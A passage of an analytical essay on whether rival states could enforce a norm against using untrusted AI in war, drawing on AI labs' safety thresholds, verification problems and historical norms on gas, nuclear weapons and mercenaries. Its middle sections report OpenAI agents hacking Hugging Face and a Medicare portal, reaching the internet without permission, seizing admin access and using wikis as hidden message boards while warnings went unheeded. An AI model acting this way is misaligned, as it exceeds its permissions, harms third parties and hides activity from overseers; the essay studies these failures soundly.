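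As models approached these levels, it became harder to judge whether they had reached them. One of Anthropic's thresholds was an AI that could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, the model did so well on most of the automatic tests that the company could no longer use them to rule this out. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Eleven thought the model probably couldn't replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools. Three thought it likely could, and two thought it already could. When Anthropic followed up with those five, they said that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic. Anthropic then reported that none of the 16 believed the model could reach the threshold.

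Online critics objected that Anthropic had followed up only with the five people who gave the inconvenient answer. Doing so can only lower the number of such answers. The five may have misunderstood the question, as Anthropic said, but some of the other eleven may have too. Anthropic expected such assessments to become much more ambiguous.

Later that month, Anthropic replaced its policy with one that dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Charbel-Raphael, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, notes that the latest version commits Anthropic to match a competitor's efforts to reduce risk from highly capable models, and to delay deployment until it has done so. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August, he argued that Anthropic should announce a pause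 too, even a symbolic one of a week. A promise to match a rival can raise standards if the rival is careful, but if every company makes only that promise, they can all keep it while their safeguards remain poor.

OpenAI's threshold had more visible effects. In August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the critical level for cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on the model unless the work met stricter controls. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and began releasing the model to selected customers two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. The 2023 framework rated models after safeguards, though someone who read it quickly might have taken "critical" to mean "stop". OpenAI could therefore argue that the release was consistent with its original promise if the safeguards reduced the risk enough, and OpenAI itself judged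 whether they did.

Changing a threshold can reflect better knowledge. In 2023, developers had little experience of testing for dangerous abilities, and Karnofsky presented if-then commitments as an emerging framework that would take time to mature. Replacing a test makes sense once every new model passes it. We can't tell from the timing of Anthropic's change whether the company had learned something or given way to pressure, because the change came just as the threshold was becoming difficult to apply. That is when a company would be most tempted to drop an awkward promise, but also when it would discover that the promise was too vague.

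The reasons for a change are more informative. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's 2026 change also referred to competitors. These changes did not correct an estimate of the danger, because a competitor's progress doesn't affect how dangerous a company's own model is. But it does affect whether stopping alone would do any good, and a company could honestly conclude that it would not. The same reasoning leads both A and B to enlist their AIs.

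The developers wrote their own rules and judged their own compliance, and no other company had promised to punish them. Their record is therefore only weak evidence about a norm that C and D would enforce. But A and B, like the developers, would have to revise their limits as they learned more. If A doubled its limit from 1,000 hours of AI planning a week to 2,000 because new tests had shown the work was safe, B could not tell from the increase alone whether A was wearing the line away. A would have to show B the tests, or the two governments would have to agree in advance that neither could change the limit alone.

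## Could anyone tell that the line had been crossed?

A can avoid arguments about the size of each step by hiding the steps. Its navy can use its AI to plan the seizure of the strait, then sail without mentioning the AI. To show that A broke the norm, an observer would have to establish that A used an AI, which AI it used, and that A had reason to distrust it, and possibly nobody outside A would know any of this.

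### What a finished plan gives away

| What an observer must establish | Trace in a war plan | Trace in a program | Trace in a drone | Who holds the best records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone used an AI | Little, once officers have rewritten it | Habits of style, perhaps | Obvious if it steers itself, but not if an AI only designed it | The staff who did the work, and the data centre |
| Which AI it was | Almost none | Perhaps faults typical of one model | The software on board, if someone captures it intact | The data centre, or the company that supplies the AI |
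| The user had reason to distrust it | None | None | None | The engineers who tested the AI |

Careless use of AI sometimes leaves recognizable mistakes. ICLR, a machine-learning conference that requires authors and reviewers to disclose their use of AI, warns that extensive or careless use often produces false claims and references to works that don't exist. A war plan that sent trucks over a bridge that doesn't exist would reveal AI use in the same way. But A's officers would check for such mistakes anyway, because they intend to use the plan.

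The bottom row is the main problem for a norm that permits trusted AI. A trusted AI and an untrusted one could write the same plan word for word. The evidence that distinguishes them is in test results, incident reports and engineers' memories, and A holds nearly all of it. If A rented its AI from a company in C, C might at least learn from the company's logs how much A had used it. If A ran the AI in its own data centres, there would be no such logs abroad.

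Records can have gaps even when no one has tampered with them. In November 2025, a faulty change at OpenAI caused entries to go missing from some audit logs on the platform other businesses use to access its models. The company discovered this only after customers reported it in February 2026. If A gave C a log with three months of gaps, C couldn't tell from the gaps alone whether A had made a similar mistake or had deleted evidence.

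Proposals for checking international agreements on AI mostly concern larger uses of AI than drafting a war plan. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into checking that a country uses its AI chips as it declares and checking that it has no undeclared uses. It covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for months. Training a leading model takes that much, but drafting a war plan with an existing model takes far less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes monitoring models in use as difficult, because inspectors would have to know about every running copy.

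People may be a better source of evidence than chips. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for a wide range of claims. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because a whistleblower programme depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year, independently of the others. If 300 people know, there is a 95% chance that at least one reports it. If ten know, the chance is about 10%. Replacing a large planning staff with an AI therefore leaves far fewer people who could report a violation.

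### An attacker without a name

OpenAI's agents broke into the platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and the company could tell that an AI had attacked it before anyone knew whose it was. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, attributed the whole intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents, which had taken many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived computing environments. But the company didn't know which model was behind them. It might have been a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or one that anyone can download and run.

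Hugging Face also relied on AI to reconstruct the attack. Its own AI agents went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually have taken days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, which Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) describes as a recently released Chinese model. C and D might similarly need an AI to catch A using one, and they might not fully trust theirs either.

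OpenAI's technical report on the incident explains how the company found out that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The agents broke in between 11 and 13 July while looking for material to help them with a test of hacking skills. On 17 July, after reading about the attack, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI to investigate strange activity on its own systems. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had put in an outside storage account, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because of the break-in. Its investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

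The two companies made the link by comparing what each had found. They had good reasons to cooperate, because OpenAI had not meant to attack anyone and both wanted to stop the damage. If A's AI broke into B's naval network, A would be very unlikely to compare lists of stolen passwords with B.

OpenAI's records also contained reasons to distrust the agents. On about 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, another alert led staff to a test run where agents were using the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal server. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed this kind of testing two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)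 concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents didn't yet see how significant the agents' messages were. So it is hard to say when OpenAI "had reason to distrust" its agents. Some of its staff had the evidence in May or June, but the people with the authority to act on it may not have understood it until July. A norm that depends on what a government knew has to specify whose knowledge counts. Otherwise A's leaders can avoid blame by making sure bad news stays with junior engineers.

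Outsiders learned about the earlier warnings because OpenAI chose to publish them. OpenAI also asked two independent research firms, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the warnings of May and June. A government at war would probably be less open than OpenAI.

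### When the operator finds out late

OpenAI's agents had broken into an Australian government website a few weeks earlier, and even the victim didn't notice. An agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patients' records.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
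|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke in | 11–13 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| The victim noticed | By 16 July | Only after OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI learned that its agents were involved | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| The public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 24 September |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing old training incidents after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI then waited about four weeks before writing to the Australian government. Documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* show that OpenAI's email went to an address for security tips from the public. Staff noticed it the next day, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.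 Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach at a press conference in New York.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Hugging Face at least knew that an AI had attacked it, but the Australian government relied on OpenAI to learn that anything had happened, that an AI had done it and whose AI it was.

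If operators find out this late, even their sincere denials are weak evidence. If C had asked OpenAI in July whether its agents had broken into any Australian government website, OpenAI's honest answer would have been that it knew of none. A might honestly give B the same answer about its own AI and also be wrong.

An observer who traces an attack to A's AI still has to work out whether anyone ordered it. Kwon told the inquiry that other people might do on purpose what OpenAI's agents had done by accident. A could order its AI into B's network and, if B caught it, claim it was a testing accident. Such accidents have happened, so C and D couldn't dismiss the excuse.

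Delay also weakens punishment. Australia did not hear about the Medicare breach for 12 weeks, and in that time A could seize the strait and fortify it. Sanctions can still deter A if it expects them eventually, but C and D may see less point in imposing them once the war is over.

These incidents are weaker evidence about a government that decides to enlist its AI, because that government knows from the start what it has done. They apply more directly to AIs that act without orders, or to a navy that doesn't know what its contractors use.

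Operators can also learn of incidents sooner if they look for them. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that this let the company alert the state of New South Wales to a later breach within 48 hours. But OpenAI also said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on reviewing about 50 petabytes of its own data for similar incidents, and such expense gives a government one more reason to avoid finding out.

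A duty to look and to report would remove some of this temptation. Australia plans to require AI companies to report such incidents immediately, which has been voluntary until now, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Australia can impose that duty on companies that want to do business there, but nobody has the same power over A.

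### Do people keep to a ban on AI?

Academic peer review offers a small test of whether people obey a rule against AI help when compliance is hard to check. For 2026, ICML, a large machine-learning conference, had one policy that banned reviewers from using AI language models and another that allowed some uses. According to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, reviewers said which policy they wanted to follow, and the organisers then told each of them which one applied. Under ICML's *LLM Policy*, the organisers could reject the papers of reviewers who broke the rules.

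Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the organisers rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because reviewers who had submitted papers of their own broke the rules on LLM use. They give the number of these reviewers as 398 in one version of their post and 506 in another.

These figures include only the violations the organisers detected. If they detected half, about twice as many reviewers broke the rules. False accusations can matter even more when violations are rare. Suppose 200 out of 10,000 reviewers use AI against the rules, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 160 guilty reviewers and 98 innocent ones, so 38% of the flagged reviewers are innocent.

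The conference also had advantages that C and D would lack. It knew who all the reviewers were, held every review they wrote and could punish offenders without anyone else's help. The reviewers were mostly trying to save a few hours, so they had little reason to hide their use of AI carefully. A would be trying to win a war, would have an intelligence service to help it hide, and would face much heavier penalties. Because of these differences, the 2% figure is very weak evidence of how often rivals would cheat. The more useful finding is that some reviewers broke a ban they had said they were willing to follow, at a conference whose organisers could check.

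The more permissive policy depended on which AI a reviewer used. Reviewers could give a paper to an AI service that kept it confidential, including an ordinary subscription if they had opted out of letting the company train on their data. The finished review didn't show whether the reviewer had opted out. Likewise, a finished piece of work wouldn't show whether the AI that helped with it was "untrusted."

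### How many breaches must each witness catch?

Yoeli and colleagues' formula for joint punishment doesn't fit hidden AI help well, because C would probably miss many real breaches and seldom see evidence of a breach that never happened. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that A breaks the norm in 20% of cases, and that each witness independently misses 60% of the breaches and gets a false alarm in 2% of the other cases.

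Out of 1,000 cases, 200 are breaches. C detects 80 of these and gets 16 false alarms, so it has evidence against A in 96 cases. D also detects 32 of the 80 breaches that C detects, and the two hardly ever share a false alarm. When C has evidence, the chance that D has it too is only about 34%. With the payoffs used earlier, C needs to be about 67% sure that D will punish A before doing so itself, so C doesn't punish A.

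If each witness catches a share s of the breaches, the general formula is

(0.2s² + 0.8 × 0.02²) / (0.2s + 0.8 × 0.02).

| Share of breaches each witness misses | How sure C is of a breach once it has evidence | How sure C is that D has evidence too |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 83% | 34% |
| 40% | 88% | 53% |
| 26% | 90% | 67% |
| 10% | 92% | 83% |

C and D can therefore punish together only if each catches roughly three-quarters of all breaches. Even with no false alarms, each would have to catch two-thirds, because the chance that D saw a breach that C saw would equal the share of breaches that D catches. If A broke the norm in only 5% of cases instead of 20%, each would need to catch about 93% of breaches, because false alarms would then make up more of the evidence.

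These figures assume that the witnesses catch breaches independently of each other. But A may be careless in some cases and careful in others. Suppose 40% of breaches are careless, and C and D both catch all of those and none of the careful ones. Each still misses 60% of breaches, but when C has evidence, D now has it too about 84% of the time. C and D could then punish the careless breaches together, though A would have a strong reason to become more careful.

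### What publication changes

Suppose both witnesses still miss 60% of breaches, independently of each other, and C finds evidence while D finds nothing. D then thinks there is a 13% chance that A broke the norm. If C publishes its evidence and D accepts it as genuine, D should raise that estimate to about 75%.

As with a shared meter, C also no longer has to guess what D has seen. Each government has read the evidence, knows that the other has read it, and knows that the other knows this. Game theorists call this common knowledge. C and D can then agree to act whenever published evidence meets a certain standard, even if each would have missed most breaches on its own.

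Publicity can also lead the operator to admit what happened, after which witnesses no longer have to wonder whether others believe the evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) notes that the statement followed the agency's own report about a German site that the agents had taken over.

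But a witness with evidence may not want to publish it. If C's proof came from a spy in A's naval headquarters, C could lose the spy by publishing it. Governments also like to choose when news comes out. The documents in Information Age show that Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before the officials were ready. The agency's head of information security planned to ask the company not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Officials who need time to repair a system have good reason to ask for this, but other governments can't act on the evidence while it stays private.

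### Why a weak denial can be enough

A denial can work even if no one believes it. Suppose C and D have both found evidence against A but haven't shared it, and that each misses 60% of breaches. Each is 83% sure that A broke the norm, but thinks there is only a 34% chance that the other has evidence too. Both hold back, so A escapes punishment even though both think it is probably guilty. This deniability protects A as long as others can't prove the breach or can't be sure that the rest believe it happened.

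A denial can have the same effect after publication. Suppose C publishes a leaked server log and A calls it a forgery. C may be 95% sure that the log is genuine, and D may privately agree. But D buys its oil from A and might use the denial as an excuse to do nothing. If C thinks there is only a 50% chance that D will publicly accept the log, C won't impose sanctions.

Under a norm against untrusted AI, A can deny a violation in several ways, and C needs different evidence to refute each one. A can claim that its officers wrote the plan. If a server log shows otherwise, A can claim that they used a different AI, one it has good grounds to trust. If the log identifies the model, A can claim that it had no reason to distrust that model, and C would need A's internal test results to prove otherwise. Suppose C thinks there is an 85% chance that D would accept the evidence on each point, independently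 of the others. The chance that D accepts all three is then about 61%, below the 67% that C needs. Under a ban on all AI help, C would have to prove only that A used an AI, and an 85% chance would be enough.

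## Did clear lines hold in earlier norms?

A ban on all AI help would leave A fewer ways to deny a breach, but this matters only if rivals obey simple bans more reliably than complicated ones. Governments have tried to hold each other to norms against poison gas, nuclear weapons and mercenaries, and to limits on submarines and bombers. Some of these norms were much clearer than others, so comparing them gives a rough test of whether clarity produces restraint.

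### Gas on European battlefields

Gas killed or injured roughly a million people in the First World War. In 1925, governments responded with the Geneva Protocol, a short treaty against using poison gas or bacteria in war. Many of them reserved the right to use gas if an enemy used it first, and the United States did not ratify the treaty until 1975. Even so, armies in Europe used almost no gas on the battlefield between 1939 and 1945. As Tannenwald (2005) notes in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, this was the first time a weapon used successfully in one war stayed unused in the next. Nazi Germany murdered millions of people with gas in those years, so its restraint in battle can't have come from a general revulsion at gas.

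Schelling credited the simplicity of "no gas" for the rule holding in World War II, but fear of retaliation probably explains at least as much. Britain, Germany and the United States all held large stocks. Franklin Roosevelt called gas "terrible and inhumane" in 1943 but promised to answer any Axis gas attack in kind. Germany had invented nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but its experts told Hitler that the Allies probably had them too. Gas was also awkward to use. It drifts with the wind and slows an advancing army, and the German army relied on horses, which are hard to protect from it.

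Two campaigns outside Europe help separate these explanations. Italy had accepted the Geneva Protocol but used mustard gas against Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Japan, which had signed the treaty without ratifying it, used gas in China but refrained from using it against American forces. "No gas" was as simple a line in Ethiopia and China as in France, but the Ethiopians and the Chinese had little or no gas to retaliate with. Fear of retaliation doesn't explain everything, though. By 1945 Japan could do little to retaliate against the United States, yet the United States did not use gas at Iwo Jima.

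The line against using gas also survived an accident. In December 1943, German bombers hit an American ship in the Italian port of Bari that was secretly carrying mustard gas bombs. The gas injured more than 600 servicemen. The Allies might have blamed a German gas attack, but an American doctor recognised the burns and traced them to the ship's cargo. Investigators would have no such injuries to examine if they suspected that an AI had helped with a battle plan.

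### Does "no gas" include tear gas?

Even "no gas" left open whether tear gas counted. In 1930, Britain said it read the Geneva Protocol as covering tear gas, but the United States disagreed. There was a good argument for the British reading, because armies in the First World War had started with irritants in 1914 and moved on to chlorine by April 1915.

The disagreement became important in Vietnam. In March 1965, journalists reported that American and South Vietnamese forces were using tear gas and similar chemicals. American officials replied that police forces around the world used the same chemicals on their own citizens, and that using them could save lives where enemy soldiers were hiding among civilians. But American troops later used tear gas to drive enemy soldiers out of bunkers and tunnels and into the open, where they were easier to kill. American aircraft also sprayed about 20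 million gallons of herbicide to strip forests and destroy crops. The United States maintained that the treaty didn't cover chemicals that killed plants.

In December 1969, the United Nations General Assembly voted by 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions, for a reading of the treaty that covered both kinds of chemical. Britain had earlier supported the broader reading, but it became inconvenient when British forces were using CS, a tear gas, in Northern Ireland. Two months after the vote, Britain announced that it no longer counted CS as covered.

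In 1975, President Gerald Ford renounced first use of herbicides in war, except to clear vegetation in and around American bases. He also renounced first use of tear gas in war, except in defensive situations where it could save lives, such as rescuing a downed pilot. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans tear gas "as a method of warfare" but allows police to use it. The convention mentions herbicides only in its preamble, which recognises a prohibition on them in other agreements.

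The resulting rule is less simple than "no gas", since police may fire tear gas at a crowd but soldiers may not fire it at an enemy. But American forces in Vietnam did not go on from tear gas to mustard or nerve gas, so one exception didn't destroy the whole norm. This is mildly encouraging for A and B, since a norm against enlisting AI would also have to allow an AI in a hospital and forbid the same AI in a naval headquarters. Still, the dispute over tear gas took decades to settle, even though both sides knew which chemical they were arguing about.

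### The red line in Syria

In August 2012, President Barack Obama said that his red line for Syria's government was "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons "moving around or being utilized". This line was imprecise in the way Altman warns about. It was unclear whether a small attack would cross it, and Obama warned of "enormous consequences" without saying what they would be.

The Syrian government tested the ambiguity, whether or not it meant to. In June 2013, the White House concluded that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons, including the nerve agent sarin, several times on a small scale. It estimated that the attacks had killed 100 to 150 people, and it promised the rebels more help. On 21 August, a much larger sarin attack struck Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States put the death toll at 1,429, while other estimates were lower. The war had already killed more than 100,000 people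 by other means, so the demand for a military response to Ghouta depended heavily on the type of weapon used.

Joint punishment was difficult even then. Britain's parliament voted against taking part in a strike, and Obama asked Congress for approval that he seemed unlikely to get. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and other countries removed and destroyed about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. The threat of a strike had failed to prevent the attack, but it probably helped to get these chemicals destroyed, which a few days of bombing could not have done.

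Syrian forces then turned to chlorine. The convention forbids using any toxic chemical as a weapon, but chlorine also purifies water, so Syria didn't have to surrender its supplies. International investigators found that Syrian government helicopters had dropped chlorine on villages in 2014 and 2015. Obama did not order a strike over chlorine, though he acknowledged in May 2015 that this use was prohibited, while pointing out that chlorine had not historically been listed as a chemical weapon.

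His successor, Donald Trump, fired 59 missiles at a Syrian air base after another sarin attack in April 2017. A year later, the United States, Britain and France struck Syria after a chlorine attack in Douma killed dozens of people. The number of deaths and the change of president may have mattered as much as the chemical. International inspectors did not formally find the Syrian air force responsible for Douma until January 2023, nearly five years after the strikes.

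AI is more like chlorine than sarin because it has common peaceful uses. Inspectors who find sarin have found a violation, since hardly anyone has a peaceful reason to keep it. If they find a tank of chlorine or a data centre, they also need evidence of what its owner did with it.

### "Just another weapon"

Nuclear weapons were not treated as a separate category at first. About 86% of Americans surveyed shortly after the Second World War approved of the atomic bombings of Japan. In the 1950s, many American leaders expected the bomb to become an ordinary weapon. President Dwight Eisenhower's administration tried to make it one, and its policy from 1953 was to consider nuclear weapons as available as other munitions. Eisenhower told reporters in 1955 that he saw no reason not to use them "just exactly as you would use a bullet". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015) contrasts this remark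 with his predecessor Harry Truman's view of them as weapons of last resort. Admiral Arthur Radford, the country's top military officer, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as people could get hold of them.

Tannenwald argues that a taboo developed despite this official resistance. By a taboo she means a shared belief that nobody may use nuclear weapons first, not just the fact that nobody has. The taboo is a bright line, but no treaty that binds the nuclear powers forbids every use. On Schelling's theory, the taboo may have succeeded because a total ban is the clearest threshold to agree on. Tannenwald considers such explanations inadequate because focal points aren't natural. People had to create the line between nuclear and conventional weapons and then defend it as engineers made smaller bombs.

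Several groups helped to create the norm against using nuclear weapons, for different reasons. Truman put the weapons under civilian control in 1946 and kept the decision to use them for himself. In 1948, a United Nations commission grouped atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons in a new category, weapons of mass destruction. The Soviet Union, which was behind in nuclear weapons, repeatedly proposed banning their use. In 1950, a communist-led peace organisation launched a petition against the bomb, and Tannenwald reports that 500 million people signed it. The habit of not using the weapons also became a precedent.

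Atomic weapons could instead have followed the precedent of ordinary bombing. Americans had already burned much of Tokyo with conventional bombs, and the air force planned to drop atomic bombs on cities in the same way. Some officials saw that a comparison with poison gas could threaten their plans. As reports of radiation deaths came out of Japan, the War Department played down the evidence, apparently because it worried that people would class atomic bombs with poison gas.

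This history suggests that A and B wouldn't have to wait for a line on AI to become obvious by itself. B might even promote a ban for selfish reasons if its AI is worse, as the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. But a movement against AI help would be much harder to build, because nobody can see that help, while campaigners against nuclear weapons could point to Hiroshima.

It is also hard to know how much the taboo restrained nuclear states. They had other reasons to hold back, including fear of a wider war and, in the early years, a small supply of bombs. The Arms Control Association's *Keeping a Tight Lid on Pandora’s Box*, a review of Tannenwald's later book, argues that such calculations probably mattered more to Truman's decisions in Korea than she allows. His secretary of state, Dean Acheson, worried that using the bomb would spread the war.

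### Would the public keep the nuclear taboo?

Researchers have tried to separate the nuclear taboo from calculation using survey experiments. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino had Americans read an invented news story about an Al Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria. In the story, the United States could attack the laboratory with conventional or nuclear missiles, and either would kill about the same number of civilians. The stated odds of destroying the laboratory varied between participants. Only about 19% preferred the nuclear strike when both weapons had a 90% chance of success, but about half did when the conventional strike had a 45% chance.

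Press and colleagues conclude that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and mostly weighs consequences. The claim of weak aversion seems too strong, because about half the participants would have given up half the chance of destroying a terrorist bomb laboratory to avoid a nuclear strike. That is a large sacrifice, though many more people would presumably have ignored the odds if there were a true taboo.

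In 2015, Sagan and Valentino tried a scenario modelled on the end of the war with Japan. In the scenario, as War on the Rocks describes it, Iran had started a war that had killed more than 10,000 American troops, and an invasion to end it would probably kill another 20,000. The alternative was an air strike on an Iranian city to force a surrender.

| Air strike offered instead of an invasion | Preferred it to the invasion |
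|---|---|
| Conventional, killing 100,000 civilians | About 67% |
| Nuclear, killing 100,000 civilians | About 56% |
| Nuclear, killing 2 million civilians | About 48% |

When the number of deaths stayed the same, making the strike nuclear reduced support by about 11 percentage points. Making the nuclear strike 20 times as deadly reduced it by about eight more. Participants therefore treated nuclear strikes differently, but *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, in The National Interest, reports that just over 59% would still have supported a president who ordered either nuclear strike.

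People give far stricter answers when a question doesn't describe a war. In a survey by UMass Amherst, 83% of Americans said that the law should never permit another nuclear strike on an area where civilians live. The two results are compatible if many people support the rule in general but abandon it when they see what they could lose by following it. A's citizens might similarly approve of a ban on untrusted AI until their navy was about to lose.

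Gelpi and Assaf (2020), in *The Trump Taboo Test*, object that such invented scenarios leave out real political stakes, so they ran an experiment before the 2016 presidential election using Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons. A survey of citizens also can't show what leaders would do, since a president must consider how allies and enemies will react. Still, if the public would tolerate nuclear use, leaders and their expectations of each other have probably done more than voters to prevent it since 1945.

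### Whose soldiers may a state hire?

The norm against mercenaries is the closest precedent for A and B, because it concerns whose help a government may accept. The worry behind it is also similar. Machiavelli warned in *The Prince* that an able mercenary captain would pursue his own power at his employer's expense, while an incompetent one would lose the war.

In 1977, governments adopted Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 47 denies mercenaries the right to be combatants or prisoners of war, so a state that captures one can try him just for fighting. A person counts as a mercenary only if he meets all six conditions in the table.

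| Condition in Article 47 | A way to escape it |
|---|---|
| A recruiter specially engaged the person to fight in this conflict | Hire them for general or long-term service |
| The person takes a direct part in the fighting | Have them train troops, plan or guard a building |
| The person is there mainly for private gain, and one side has promised much more than it pays comparable soldiers of its own | Claim a belief in the cause, or keep the official pay low |
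| The person is not a citizen of either side or a resident of territory it controls | Grant citizenship |
| The person is not in the armed forces of either side | Enrol them, as France does with its Foreign Legion |
| No state outside the conflict sent the person on official duty as one of its soldiers | Arrange for a friendly state to send them |

Even a prosecutor with a 90% chance of proving each condition, independently of the others, would prove all six only about 53% of the time. The third is especially hard to prove because it depends on motive. In 1976, a British inquiry led by Lord Diplock, set up after British mercenaries were recruited for Angola, warned that a definition based on motive would be unworkable. The historian Geoffrey Best later mocked the definition for being so easy to escape.

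Percy (2007), in *Mercenaries*, argues that the law against mercenaries is weak because the norm against them was strong. States wanted the definition to capture exactly what they found wrong with mercenaries and to separate them from other foreign fighters. In a book of the same name, Percy describes one objection to force outside legitimate control and another to the mercenary's motives. A ban on all foreign fighters would have been much easier to enforce, but it would also have covered volunteers who fought for a cause and foreigners who served openly in a national army. The drafters excluded these people, which created loopholes. According to an abstract in the University of Alberta's *Subaltern Voices Series* (2007), Percy believes the resulting law has never controlled the use of mercenaries and probably never could.

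Others give governments less credit. Fotherby (2009) says African states led the campaign for a ban after mercenaries fought against their independence, but blames the ban's fatal weaknesses on deference to powerful European states. *Challenging the Strength of the Anti-Mercenary Norm* (2018) finds that policymakers were largely indifferent to mercenaries in several periods, including the Crimean War and decolonisation, and concludes that the norm often gives way to national interests. States may also have hired few mercenaries for much of the twentieth century simply because conscription gave them large armies of their own.

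Percy's explanation of the loopholes is convincing even if she overestimates the norm. A and B would face the same temptation. They object to an AI that may turn on its users, so they would want a definition that excludes the AIs they trust. Each condition they added to make the definition fairer would give A another way to avoid it.

*Mercenarism 2.0* (2008) argues that the existing bans on mercenaries would be hard to apply to most modern military companies, and that states which wanted to keep hiring them could easily evade a ban. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Mercenaries, Private Security, and the Civilian Cost of Outsourced Coercion* adds that unclear legal status makes it harder to assign responsibility, which makes the use of hired force easier to deny. For years, Russia denied controlling the Wagner Group, whose fighters served its interests in Ukraine, Syria and Africa. In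 June 2023, Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, sent an armed column towards Moscow. It turned back the next day, and President Vladimir Putin soon said that the state had fully funded the group.

The denials suggest that Russia saw some disadvantage in being caught, so the norm still had some force. But neither the norm nor the danger to Russia itself stopped it from relying on Wagner.

### Were the most precise rules kept best?

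These cases differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of clarity. *Which norms matter* (Legro, 1997) makes a more controlled comparison of three norms in the same war. Legro asked how specific each norm was, how well it had lasted and how widely governments accepted it. If these qualities explained restraint, the rules on submarines should have held best, followed by those on gas and then those on bombing.

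| Norm before 1939 | What happened in Europe |
|---|---|
| Submarines must not sink a merchant ship before putting its crew and passengers in safety, unless it refuses to stop or resists | The rule collapsed within months |
| Armies must not use gas | Almost complete restraint in battle |
| Bombers should spare civilians, though governments had never adopted the detailed rules that experts drafted in 1923 | Britain and Germany largely spared each other's cities at first, then bombed them heavily |

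A German submarine sank the passenger liner *Athenia* without warning on the day Britain entered the war, apparently because the captain mistook it for a warship. Germany then removed the limits on its submarines in stages, for example by allowing attacks on ships that used their radios or sailed without lights. Britain and the United States later fought unrestricted submarine campaigns too. At Nuremberg, the judges found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the submarine rules, but they did not base his sentence on this because the British and Americans had fought in similar ways.

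Legro's explanation is organisational culture, or each service's beliefs about the right way to fight. The German navy saw submarines as a way to attack trade, so it prepared to use them that way and pressed for fewer limits. Britain's air force believed in winning wars by bombing the enemy's homeland. No major army had built its plans around gas, and many officers disliked it. On this view, soldiers kept the norm against gas because they didn't want to use it anyway.

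Culture can also shape the norm itself. Goddard and Larkin argue that American air forces' commitment to precision bombing led to the growing norm against hitting civilians. The usual account is that the norm led to the commitment.

Legro's comparison is good evidence that a detailed treaty isn't enough, but weaker evidence against simple lines. The submarine rule was precise on paper, yet a captain had to judge through a periscope whether a ship was armed or resisting, and "no gas" required no such judgment. Obeying the submarine rule was also a large military sacrifice, because a submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its main advantage and might be rammed or shelled. Three norms in one war are too few to tell how much of the difference came from clarity, the sacrifice required, or culture.

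Military culture gives A and B a reason to agree on a ban before their armed forces depend on AI. Officers who take pride in their own planning might welcome a ban, but a generation of officers who had planned every exercise with an AI would probably see it as an order to fight without a tool they need.

### Which of these features does AI help share?

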